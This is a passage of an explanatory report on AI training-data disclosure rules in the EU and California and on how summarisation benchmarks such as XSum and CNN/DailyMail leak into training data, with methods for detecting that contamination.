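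The obligation to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though all six have published some since. The AI Office can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The office will not check whether a developer used a specific work.

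By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but did not. The 46 include Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that beat human writers on coherence in Liu and Whitehouse's comparison. The lab grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ and D+ respectively, Claude Opus 5's C and D+, and that of the open model Apertus 1.5 B+ and A+. These grades reflect how well a developer has completed the form, which requires little detail about some kinds of data. Bria 3.2's summary received B+ and A+, but its developer trained the model only on licensed data, which requires relatively little disclosure, as Blankvoort and colleagues note.

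An evaluator should also check how old a training-data summary is. A developer that trains a model further has up to six months to update the summary, or less if the new data requires a significant change. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the August collection date may not apply to a later version.

### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The categories include the datasets' sources or owners and the number and types of data points, according to Johnston in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. Johnston suspects from the formatting that Anthropic had a chatbot write its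 disclosure, and doubts that the company takes the law seriously.

A developer that named XSum in its summary would confirm that it had used the dataset, but not necessarily which split. BBC articles from a web crawl would probably be listed under a broad heading such as public web data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

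xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in breach of the First, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out. In early March 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so California can still enforce the law.

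Another California bill, AB 412, which lawmakers were considering in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. News articles are copyrighted, so such a list could show whether a developer had used the article about the plane. It might not show whether the copy included the reference sentence, or whether anyone had rated summaries of the story.

### Scores for transparency

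*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, with OpenAI's score falling by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Part of the decline in the average may be due to the researchers substantially changing the indicators and adding new companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

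Twenty of the indicators concern data. They cover details such as the five largest sources of licensed data and the instructions given to people who create data. Preference comparisons don't have an indicator of their own. Another indicator covers whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks it reports. No company did this adequately, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall.

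Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and shared no information about their training data. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. A high score doesn't guarantee disclosure elsewhere, though, as four of IBM's Granite models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing EU summaries.

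### The reasons for withholding

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving the details out of its GPT-4 report. xAI has made the fullest case about competition. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's argument that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry". A rival that knew which sources had worked could indeed save much of that time and money. The European Commission accepted part of this argument, and its template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mixture of sources.

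The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secret. This doesn't fully answer xAI, because a selection of other people's texts can be valuable even if the texts are public. CAIDP also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply with the law, which makes xAI's prediction look exaggerated. But if the two companies' disclosures are as general as their EU summaries, they would show only that vague disclosure is harmless.

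Neither of OpenAI's reasons justifies secrecy about a news benchmark. Rivals can already download XSum and would gain little from learning that OpenAI had trained on it. Disclosing the number of BBC articles in the training data would not help anyone undo a developer's filtering of dangerous material, though details of how the filtering works might.

Copyright is a more convincing explanation for why developers don't disclose their news sources. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other newspapers followed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books. The Commission designed its summaries partly to help rightsholders enforce their claims, so a developer that lists news sites may be giving evidence to someone who later sues it. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that the summaries it read in August mentioned none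 of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. One such source was Reddit, which had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. These omissions fit the explanation, although the developers also left out many sources that nobody had sued over.

Lawsuits can force developers to disclose training data, but the disclosure may be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this number "seems rather fanciful to me". Plaintiffs also ask about their own works, so an evaluator is unlikely to find a benchmark's test split in the court documents.

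Contracts are another obstacle. Wan and colleagues note that AI developers have licensed data from news publishers, but that little is known about the terms. The EU asks for few details about licensed data because the publishers already know what they have licensed. Evaluators don't know, and a publisher's archive may contain complete stories with their highlight bullets. OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" when asked whether it had commercial licences. It said that its broad partnerships may include access to archives that are not public. Confidentiality may be a good reason to withhold prices and the names of data vendors, but the same reason doesn't necessarily apply to whether an archive contains benchmark articles.

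Privacy is the best reason for not publishing users' conversations, which can contain medical details or confidential documents. WildChat could publish its conversations because its users had agreed to it, but most ChatGPT users have not. A developer can still search the conversations itself and report how many contain a benchmark article.

The last reason is the burden of keeping records. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the information needed to identify copyrighted works often doesn't exist and can't realistically be obtained. This objection is strong for a crawl of billions of pages, since a web page may not show who owns its text. The EU lets developers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps in their training-data summaries if filling them would be a disproportionate burden. But developers can check for a benchmark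 without knowing who owns the text. The developers of Olmo 3, Nemotron 3.5 and Apertus 1.5 already search their data for benchmark items, and could add 11,334 news articles to the search.

Critics reply more broadly that secrecy leaves the public dependent on the companies' own accounts. The Knight Institute argues in its brief to the Ninth Circuit, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency laws can break up "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions. Evaluators, like the public, depend on those company accounts.

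An evaluator can ask the developer for counts instead of the training data itself. For each training stage, the developer would report how many of XSum's test articles are in the data, and how many of their reference sentences. It would also report how many of the articles have summaries that people or models rated for use in training. These counts would not reveal the data mixture, contract terms or conversations. The BBC would still learn from them that the developer had copied its articles, so a company that fears a lawsuit may decline to answer. In that case, the evaluator should report the overlap as unknown, even if the developer describes its decontamination as thorough.

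## How benchmark articles and summaries get into training data

A developer can train on XSum or CNN/DailyMail without downloading either one, because both were built from news pages on the open web that a web crawl may also have collected. Benchmark material also reaches models through instruction datasets, human ratings and the outputs of older models. Some of these routes expose the model to the exact reference summaries, and others only to their style.

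### Six routes

| Route | Usual training stage | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled news page | pretraining | the article and the reference summary, in the order of the page |
| Copy of the dataset file | pretraining | the article and the reference, paired as in the test |
| The benchmark's training split | instruction tuning | the form and style of the references, from other articles |
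| Preference data on benchmark articles | reward modelling or DPO | people's opinions of summaries of the test article, sometimes including the reference |
| Another model's summaries | supervised fine-tuning | a different summary of the test article |
| Choice of checkpoint by benchmark score | any | no text, but a version of the model that happens to suit the test |

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, distinguish between benchmarks made from existing web pages and benchmarks that somebody uploaded afterwards. They studied C4, a corpus of 365 million web pages filtered from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl. To look for uploaded copies, they searched the unfiltered crawl for phrases from well-known classification benchmarks on GitHub, but found no copy of a dataset. This result offers little reassurance now, because developers also take data directly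 from GitHub and Hugging Face. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so blocking the original file is not enough.

The training split should contain no information about the test articles, but XSum splits its articles at random. If the BBC ran three stories about one trial, two could be in the training split and the third in the test split. A model trained on the first two would already have learned names and facts that appear in the third story's reference summary. CNN/DailyMail's split by date mostly prevents this, because the validation month, March 2015, separates the training articles from the test articles. Only a story that began before March and was still in the news in April could appear in both.

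Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate the reported score without leaving any evidence in the training data. Suppose a developer has ten equally good checkpoints whose ROUGE-1 scores on the test differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and reports the highest score. That score will be, on average, about 0.8 points above the checkpoints' true level.

The usual protection is to choose models on validation articles and report results on test articles. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) did this when they fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, on small numbers of examples. Stiennon and colleagues split their validation data, using one part to select models and the other for the final evaluation. Testing other people's models on validation articles, as the ten-model comparison of GPT-3 and its rivals did, loses some of this protection because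 the developers may have used those same articles to choose their models.

### One BBC match report

Dodge and colleagues found XSum references in C4, including one from a football report about how Grimsby "fought back from two goals down to beat Aldershot" and improved their play-off hopes. BBC pages put a sentence like this between the headline and the rest of the report, and XSum stores it separately as the reference.

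A crawler copies the page with the opening sentence still in place. C4's filters then drop every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Headlines rarely end in a full stop, so the filters would normally delete the headline and keep the opening sentence. The cleaned document would begin with the reference summary, followed by the text the model has to summarise in the test.

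In many other benchmarks, the source page is less likely to include the answer. QNLI, for example, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of its test sentences in C4 but only 1.8% of its questions. A developer who has crawled Wikipedia can plausibly say that the model has seen QNLI's source text but not the test answers. The same claim about XSum would require evidence that every copy of the source page was missing its opening sentence.

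Material from benchmarks outside news also gets into training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a website with question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The site's content is in DCLM, a web corpus that Ai2 used to pretrain OLMo 2.

The order of text on a page affects what a model can learn from it. Most language models are trained to predict text from left to right. On the BBC page the reference comes before the report, so the model is trained to predict the report from the reference, which is the reverse of what the test requires. A dataset file that puts the report first trains the model in the same direction as the test, so it is a more direct leak than the crawled page.

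PEGASUS differs in its pretraining. Its developers removed the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of a document and trained the model to generate them from what was left. An opening sentence that sums up a story is a likely candidate for removal. If the Grimsby page was in the pretraining data and the procedure picked that sentence, the model was trained on nearly the same task that XSum sets, using an article from XSum's test set.

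### Five forms of contamination

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define contamination as any leak that hints at the right answer to even one test item. They describe each form of contamination as a function applied to the test set. Some functions change only which article-summary pairs leak or where they end up, while others alter the pairs themselves. They tested five forms for summarisation.

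| Form | What the training data contains | How it could happen with the Grimsby item |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | the test split, unchanged | a crawler copies the dataset file |
| Distributed | intact pairs, scattered among other documents | a developer shuffles the file into other text |
| Masked | the reference without the article | a crawler copies a file of references that somebody uses for scoring |
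| Noised | the article with a different summary | another model summarises the match report |
| Reformatted | the reference first, then the article | a crawler copies the BBC page |

Real leaks usually combine several of these. A crawl collects only some of the BBC's pages, each with the reference first, and scatters them among millions of others. If D is the test set, the contaminated part of the training data is

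f(D) = distribute(reformat(select(D))).

Summarisation needs its own analysis because reference summaries in the training data can help a model even without their articles. In a test that asks whether a review is positive or negative, a list of answers is useless without the reviews. But a reference summary names the people and events in the story, so a model could match it to the article even if it had never seen the two together.

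Noising covers any alternative correct answer, including a paraphrase of the reference. Palavalli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the test articles and compared the results with the references. The summaries scored 38.7 on ROUGE-1 and 14.1 on ROUGE-2 for CNN/DailyMail, and 24.2 and 4.9 for XSum. A model that had memorised them would gain little on XSum's automatic scores, but they could still do well with human raters, who don't compare summaries with the reference's wording. The leak is worse if the model that wrote the summaries had memorised the references, because its summaries may then repeat them.

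A newer classification, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), groups types of contamination by the countermeasure each one defeats. It cites work on search-time contamination, in which a model with web access finds the test material during the test. Such a model can open the BBC page even if it never trained on it, so evaluators should switch off web search.

### Disagreements over the definition

Palavalli and colleagues exclude two kinds of training, though they accept that both are likely to raise scores. The first, which they call transductive learning, is training on the test articles without their summaries. The second, which they call prior task understanding, is learning the task from different items, including by fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training split. They also accept that this second kind may make it wrong to call a result "zero-shot".

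Other researchers define contamination differently. According to Palavalli and colleagues, a 2023 position paper by Oscar Sainz and others counts raw test text in the training data as one of three kinds of contamination, and a 2024 paper by Minhao Jiang and others also counts test inputs without answers. *DCR* (2025), which proposes a way to measure contamination, goes further, with four levels: a "label level" for the test split, a "data level" for the training split, and two lower levels for papers that cite the benchmark and general writing about the task.

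The disagreement arises partly because evaluators ask different questions. The narrow definition is right for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could have copied the answer to a particular item, and counting papers about summarisation as contamination would make almost every model contaminated. But training on XSum's training split is clearly relevant if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can summarise without having practised on similar examples. Reporting separately whether the training data contained the articles, the references and the training split is therefore more informative than a single "contaminated" label.

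A definition of contamination that excludes test articles found without their summaries is also harder to apply to news than to most tasks. Someone has to check that the copies lack the opening sentence or bullets used as the reference summary, and matching the article text doesn't show that.

### Measured overlap in open corpora

Two teams have measured how many of XSum's test references are in C4. Dodge and colleagues searched for each reference word for word, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, and found 1,756 of the 11,334, or 15.5%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead calculated what fraction of the pairs of neighbouring words in a reference also occurred in a web page. The Grimsby reference has 17 words, so 16 pairs, and a page with 13 of them would pass the looser of their two thresholds, 0.8. They found overlap for 15% to 20% of the references.

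A page can contain all the pairs without containing the sentence, so the second method could overcount. But the exact search produced a figure in the same range, which suggests that most of the overlap is real. Neither search shows whether the article was next to the reference, and some matches could come from pages that list several stories with their opening sentences.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found no significant overlap for CNN/DailyMail. One possible reason is that its references have several sentences, which makes a near-complete match less likely. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained 24.9% of the short summaries in a benchmark of Reddit stories but only 1.9% of the long ones. C4's filters would also have deleted any CNN/DailyMail highlight bullets that lacked a final full stop. The CNN/DailyMail result covers only the references, so the Daily Mail stories may still be in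 C4.

The XSum figure could easily be higher for other training data. C4 comes from a single edition of Common Crawl, and its filters removed about two-thirds of the English pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used 41 monthly editions from 2016 to 2019. The overlapping articles are also not a random sample of the test split, because C4's filters dropped any page with a word on a list of supposedly offensive terms. The list includes "sex", so a BBC report of a trial for a sex offence would be missing.

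Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also did not report the overlap with HugeNews, the other corpus they used to pretrain PEGASUS. HugeNews contains 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like sites, dated 2013 to 2019. PEGASUS had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.2 on XSum when pretrained on HugeNews, compared with 45.2 when pretrained on C4. Training on more news may explain the gain, but HugeNews is also more likely than C4 to contain the test stories.

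*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared many benchmarks with four open collections of web and other text, and found that the overlap varied greatly between collections. The table gives its results for three summarisation benchmarks.

| Benchmark | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (headlines for news stories) | 0.15% | 0.36% | 1.18% | 2.82% |
| AESLC (subject lines for emails) | 1.57% | 0.31% | 45.49% | 0.10% |
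| BillSum (summaries of US bills) | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

AESLC's emails come from the Enron archive, which the Pile also includes. Adding one source to a corpus can therefore raise overlap from almost nothing to nearly half of a benchmark. An evaluator can't assume that XSum's 15% overlap with C4 also holds for a corpus that includes a licensed news archive.

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) summarises a public database of such findings, with 566 entries from 23 contributors. It lists XSum's validation or test split as present in C4, OSCAR, the Pile and RedPajama-V2, and as contaminating GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. For closed models, the entries depend on the developer's own check or on what outsiders could infer from the model's outputs.

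Any overlap is enough for an entry, so the list doesn't show how serious each case is. CNN/DailyMail isn't in the report's tables of contaminated sets, but that may only mean nobody had submitted a positive finding by June 2024, when Sainz and colleagues compiled the report.

A model may not have seen a reference summary even if its training corpus contains it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues stopped training the smaller version of PEGASUS before it had gone through all of C4. Developers can also filter out benchmark text before training, but the filter can fail. Dodge and colleagues say that OpenAI discovered a bug in GPT-3's filter only after training, when retraining was too expensive.

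More recent filters still tend to leave out summarisation benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining corpus, searched about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks and found matches in only 243. It calls the resulting data "contamination-free", but all nine benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, so a complete copy of XSum would have passed through the filter unless it matched text from one of them.

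### Ratings of benchmark articles

Preference overlap can occur even if the developer has removed every copy of the benchmark from the pretraining data. The best-documented source is the data that Stiennon and colleagues released with their 2020 experiment. One folder contains comparisons of Reddit summaries, and another contains ratings from 1 to 7, including some of CNN/DailyMail summaries. The instructions give a single command that downloads both. If a developer lists the release among its training data, readers still need to know which folder it used.

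Stiennon and colleagues show a sample record from the ratings. The article, a Daily Mail story about the footballer Moussa Sissoko, is marked as part of the test split, and the summary is the benchmark's own reference. A labeller gave the summary 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. The labeller complained that it didn't properly cover the teams, the match or the result, and wrote "13th??" about Newcastle's league position, which the article doesn't mention.

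Preference data doesn't always include the reference summary, because raters can compare two machine-written ones. This record includes the reference, the article and an explanation of what a reader disliked, so training on its text would be both preference overlap and contamination as Palavalli and colleagues define it.

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* confirms that OpenAI did not train its 2020 models on these news ratings. Other projects did train on judgements of CNN/DailyMail summaries, including one by Ziegler's team in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues also cite work from that year by Florian Böhm and others, who fitted a reward model to ratings of about 2,500 summaries.

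A developer can turn ratings into preferences by pairing summaries of the same article. If another summary of the Sissoko story scored 6, the developer would label it as preferred and the reference, which scored 3, as rejected. DPO would then make the language model more likely to write the preferred summary and less likely to write the reference. On this article, human ratings could rise while ROUGE fell, so an evaluator who looked only for suspiciously high ROUGE scores would miss the overlap.

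With PPO, the language model trains on the reward model's scores for its own summaries, never directly on the rated texts. It can learn what raters wanted from the Sissoko story if the developer also uses that story as a prompt. Otherwise, it can learn only their general preferences, such as for summaries that name the teams and give the result.

This effect is inferred from how the training works, not measured, and there is reason to expect it to be modest. The 6.7B reward model from 2020 was trained only on Reddit comparisons, yet it predicted labellers' choices between news summaries almost as well as another labeller could. Ratings of news summaries may therefore add little to a reward model's ability to predict general preferences. They would help mainly on the rated articles, which evaluators can easily leave out if the ratings are public. SummEval's ratings, for example, cover only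 100 of CNN/DailyMail's 11,490 test articles. A developer's private ratings are a greater problem, because an evaluator doesn't know which articles to leave out.

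## Testing a model for overlap without seeing its training data

If a developer won't say whether it trained a model on XSum or CNN/DailyMail, an evaluator can still test the model for signs that it has memorised them. The model may be able to recite a reference summary, pick it out from close variants, or predict it unusually well. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its token probabilities or internal states, which usually means a model with public weights.

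All the tests assume that training leaves a trace and that nothing else produces the same trace. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a 2024 review of 50 papers on detection, found that researchers often hadn't checked these assumptions and that some of them fail in practice. None of the tests is as reliable as searching the training data itself.

### Finishing a reference summary

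Guided completion tests whether a model can recite text from a dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, named the dataset and split in the prompt, gave the first part of a reference summary, and asked the model to finish it exactly as it appears in the dataset. For XSum, they cut the one-sentence summary partway through and left out the article, so a model that had never seen the sentence would have to guess the rest. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten random items from each split.

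"Time Travel in LLMs" compares two rules for deciding whether a model has seen a dataset. Both use a prompt that names the dataset, gives the model the start of a text from it and asks for the rest. The overlap rule also needs a second prompt that doesn't name the dataset. The result is positive if the model's completions score significantly higher for similarity to the originals, on ROUGE-L or a learned measure, when the prompt names the dataset. Under the matching rule, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near-exact matches count as positive.

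The matching rule flagged GPT-4 on XSum's test split but not on its training split, and two human experts who applied the same rule agreed. For GPT-3.5, the experts found two near-exact matches in XSum's test split that the GPT-4 judge had missed. This was their only disagreement with the judge across 28 combinations of model and split. The overlap rule did flag GPT-4 on XSum's training split, where naming the dataset raised ROUGE-L from 0.18 to 0.38, but the experts did not find enough matches there to flag it.

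The experts judged the same completions as GPT-4 and didn't know what OpenAI had trained on, so these agreement rates measure how well GPT-4 recognises a match, not how often the test detects contamination.

The difference between XSum's two splits is also weak evidence. XSum was split at random, so a web crawl would have collected both splits at about the same rate. In a later test, GPT-4 completed 7 of 100 items from the test split exactly or nearly exactly. If it could also do this for 7% of the training split, a sample of ten items from that split would include none of them 48% of the time.

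A model can produce a near-exact match without having memorised the text. In one item from a different dataset, the prompt said that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman were both named Kal-el. GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el", which counted as a near-exact match for "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el". A model could have written that sentence from the prompt alone. XSum prompts reveal less of the answer, but the start of a news sentence can still narrow down its ending.

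Golchin and Surdeanu also trained GPT-3.5 on part of XSum's training split and parts of two other datasets, and the model then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly. But they had put the dataset's title and split name beside every training item, much as the test prompt does. A BBC page doesn't contain the words "XSum" or "test split", so naming the dataset may not help a model recall a sentence it learned from a web crawl.

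Refusals are another problem, because developers try to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted text. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older test that asks for the first items of a dataset, and GPT-4's answers were inconclusive for all 14 splits. An evaluator should record a refusal as a missing result rather than a negative one.

### Picking the original from a list

Recognising a sentence is easier than reciting it, so *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests recognition. It uses GPT-4 to write variants of each reference summary that keep its meaning and structure but change some words. In one XSum reference, Premier Inn "has announced it is investing £35m" in hotels in Edinburgh, which a variant changes to "has revealed it is allocating £35m". Each question gives the model the original, three variants and a "none of the provided options" choice, and the model answers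 with one letter.

Models favour some letters over others, so the researchers first ran a quiz containing only variants. They noted which letters the model chose less than 20% of the time, then put the originals at each of those letters in turn. The highest percentage of originals chosen is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for guessing:

lower estimate = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

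where p_o is the proportion of questions in which the model chose the original, and p_e is how often it chose the same letter when that letter held a variant. For GPT-3.5 on XSum, p_o was 0.79 and the lower estimate was 0.784, which corresponds to a p_e of 0.03.

The quiz gave far higher figures than completion did on 100 items from XSum's test split.

| Model | Completed exactly or nearly | Original chosen in the quiz |
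|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 79% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 11% |

To measure the error rates, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were newer than the models. When all 100 quiz items came from those 1,000, the quiz identified 70% to 87% of them, while completion found at most 1%. So a model may be able to recite almost none of the items it was trained on. When none of the quiz items came from the 1,000, the quiz still flagged 2% to 5% of them.

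GPT-4's 95% is harder to interpret. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) point out in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* that the variants often read less naturally than the original, so a model may choose the sentence that sounds most like a journalist's. The variants-only quiz can't reveal this preference because it contains no original. The low false positive rates suggest that the problem was small for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on those two datasets, but that experiment didn't include GPT-4, which may be a better judge of style.

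An evaluator can check whether a score on XSum suggests contamination by giving the model the same quiz on opening sentences from BBC stories published after its training cutoff. If the model chooses the original 60% of the time on those sentences, a score of 60% on XSum is no evidence of contamination.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Samuel and colleagues ran five tests on several models, including GPT-4, and eight datasets. On AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, GPT-4 chose the original in 72% to 74% of quiz questions but completed none of the ten items from either split. Golchin and Surdeanu had used the same completion test and flagged both splits for GPT-4.

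In another experiment, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on benchmark items after replacing the answers with step-by-step reasoning. None of the five tests detected this reliably. Training on machine-written summaries of XSum articles also replaces the original answers, so the tests may miss this overlap too.

More recent work hasn't produced an error rate that holds for every model. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tests that need only a model's outputs and finds that their performance varies substantially between models. The comparison also had to rely on assumptions about which texts the models had trained on.

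### Comparing old and new BBC articles

If a model's token probabilities are available, an evaluator can measure how well it predicts a benchmark without asking it to recite anything. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low for text that the model predicts well. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, uses its logarithm,

P(d) = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ q(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in text d, and q is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/8, P is 3 bits. If every token has a probability of 1/4, P is 2 bits.

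Li calculated the average perplexity of XSum items (article plus summary) and of two sets of BBC articles of similar length. The old articles came from the period covered by the models' training data, and Li treated them as memorised. The new articles dated from June 2023, after the models' release. A benchmark tests positive for overlap if its perplexity is closer to that of the old articles than to that of the new ones. XSum tested positive for GPT-3 and for three sizes of LLaMA, and the 30B LLaMA model predicted XSum better than it predicted the old articles.

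Better prediction of XSum articles than of 2023 articles doesn't establish that the models had trained on XSum. Text written up to 2019 contains more about the politicians, companies and footballers of 2015 than about those of 2023, so a model trained on it should predict a 2015 story better even if that story wasn't in the training data. To separate the effect of training on the articles from the effect of training on other text about the period, Li would have needed old BBC articles that were definitely absent from the training data.

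The test also mainly measures the article, because the reference summary makes up only about 5% of an average XSum item. An evaluator who wants to test the reference should give the model the article and calculate the perplexity of the reference alone.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The test scores the text and classifies it as training data if the score is above a threshold. One widely used score, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, and a memorised text contains fewer. In the XSum reference about the plane, "Portugal" should have a low probability under a model with access only to the truncated article, but not under one that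 has memorised the opening sentence.

Researchers usually report AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. An evaluator still has to choose a threshold score for classifying a text as training data, and Samuel and colleagues note that the paper introducing Min-K% Prob doesn't supply one.

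Some early results from membership tests looked good because the training texts were older than the comparison texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a check with Wikipedia articles that the developers had held out of training. The tests still separated these articles from ones written after 2023, although the model had trained on neither set, so they were detecting the difference in date.

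Some methods can sort the texts without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that dates and small differences in how researchers collected the texts can be enough. *SoK* (2024) used a classifier that uses only the words in each text and found strong differences between the two groups in all six datasets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that a newer version of one popular Wikipedia test only moves the boundary date, so it probably has the same flaw.

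Most tests of whether a text was in a model's pretraining data do little better than guessing when the texts inside and outside that data are comparable. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model trains on an enormous amount of text, often only once, so each document may leave little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data can also share many phrases. Such overlap is likely to be common in news, where many outlets print the same agency report.

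An evaluator who compared Daily Mail stories from April 2015 with stories from 2026 would therefore risk a false positive with almost any model. *SoK* recommends random splits, and XSum has one. Its training and test references don't differ systematically in date or topic, so if a model predicts the training references significantly better than the test references, it has probably trained on the training split, and the result is good evidence of task exposure.

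Finding no gap would be much less informative. The model might have trained on neither split, on both, or on crawled BBC pages, which would cover the two splits about equally. This comparison doesn't work for CNN/DailyMail because its splits cover different dates.

Another test can detect a copy of the dataset file in the training data by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled order. Samuel and colleagues found no significant difference for Llama 3 on their eight datasets. The test would miss XSum articles that entered the pretraining data through a crawl of the BBC's website, which is the most likely route, because a crawl wouldn't preserve the dataset's order.

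### Why reinforcement learning is harder to detect

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both make the training text more probable, and perplexity tests look for that increase. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, explain that reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for whole answers it has written. If a developer used the plane story as a prompt at this stage, the model could learn to write a summary that the reward model scored highly without the BBC's sentence becoming any more probable.

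In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) found that membership tests for preference data worked better on models trained with DPO than on models trained with PPO, which uses the preference data only to train the reward model. Their experiments covered two datasets. Their theoretical analysis also suggests that DPO fits its preference data more closely and generalises less well.

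A perplexity test may miss overlap that comes from preference training. When a developer labels a benchmark's reference summary as rejected, DPO makes that summary less probable relative to the preferred one, so training on it could make it look unfamiliar in the test. Feng and colleagues' test compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, and can examine the prompt and both answers together. An evaluator needs the suspected pairs to run it, so it could be used with OpenAI's published news ratings but not with a developer's private ones.

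### Self-Critique and LaRA

Tao and colleagues designed a test called Self-Critique for models trained with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, then sees its own answer and has to produce a different one. At each token, the test records the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next. The score is

score = cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences × (shorter length / longer length).

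If the similarity is 0.90 and the answers are 40 and 50 tokens long, the score is 0.90 × 40/50 = 0.72. A high score suggests that the model has difficulty answering in a different way. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that it was rewarded for answering that question during training. The test needs token probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens at each step.

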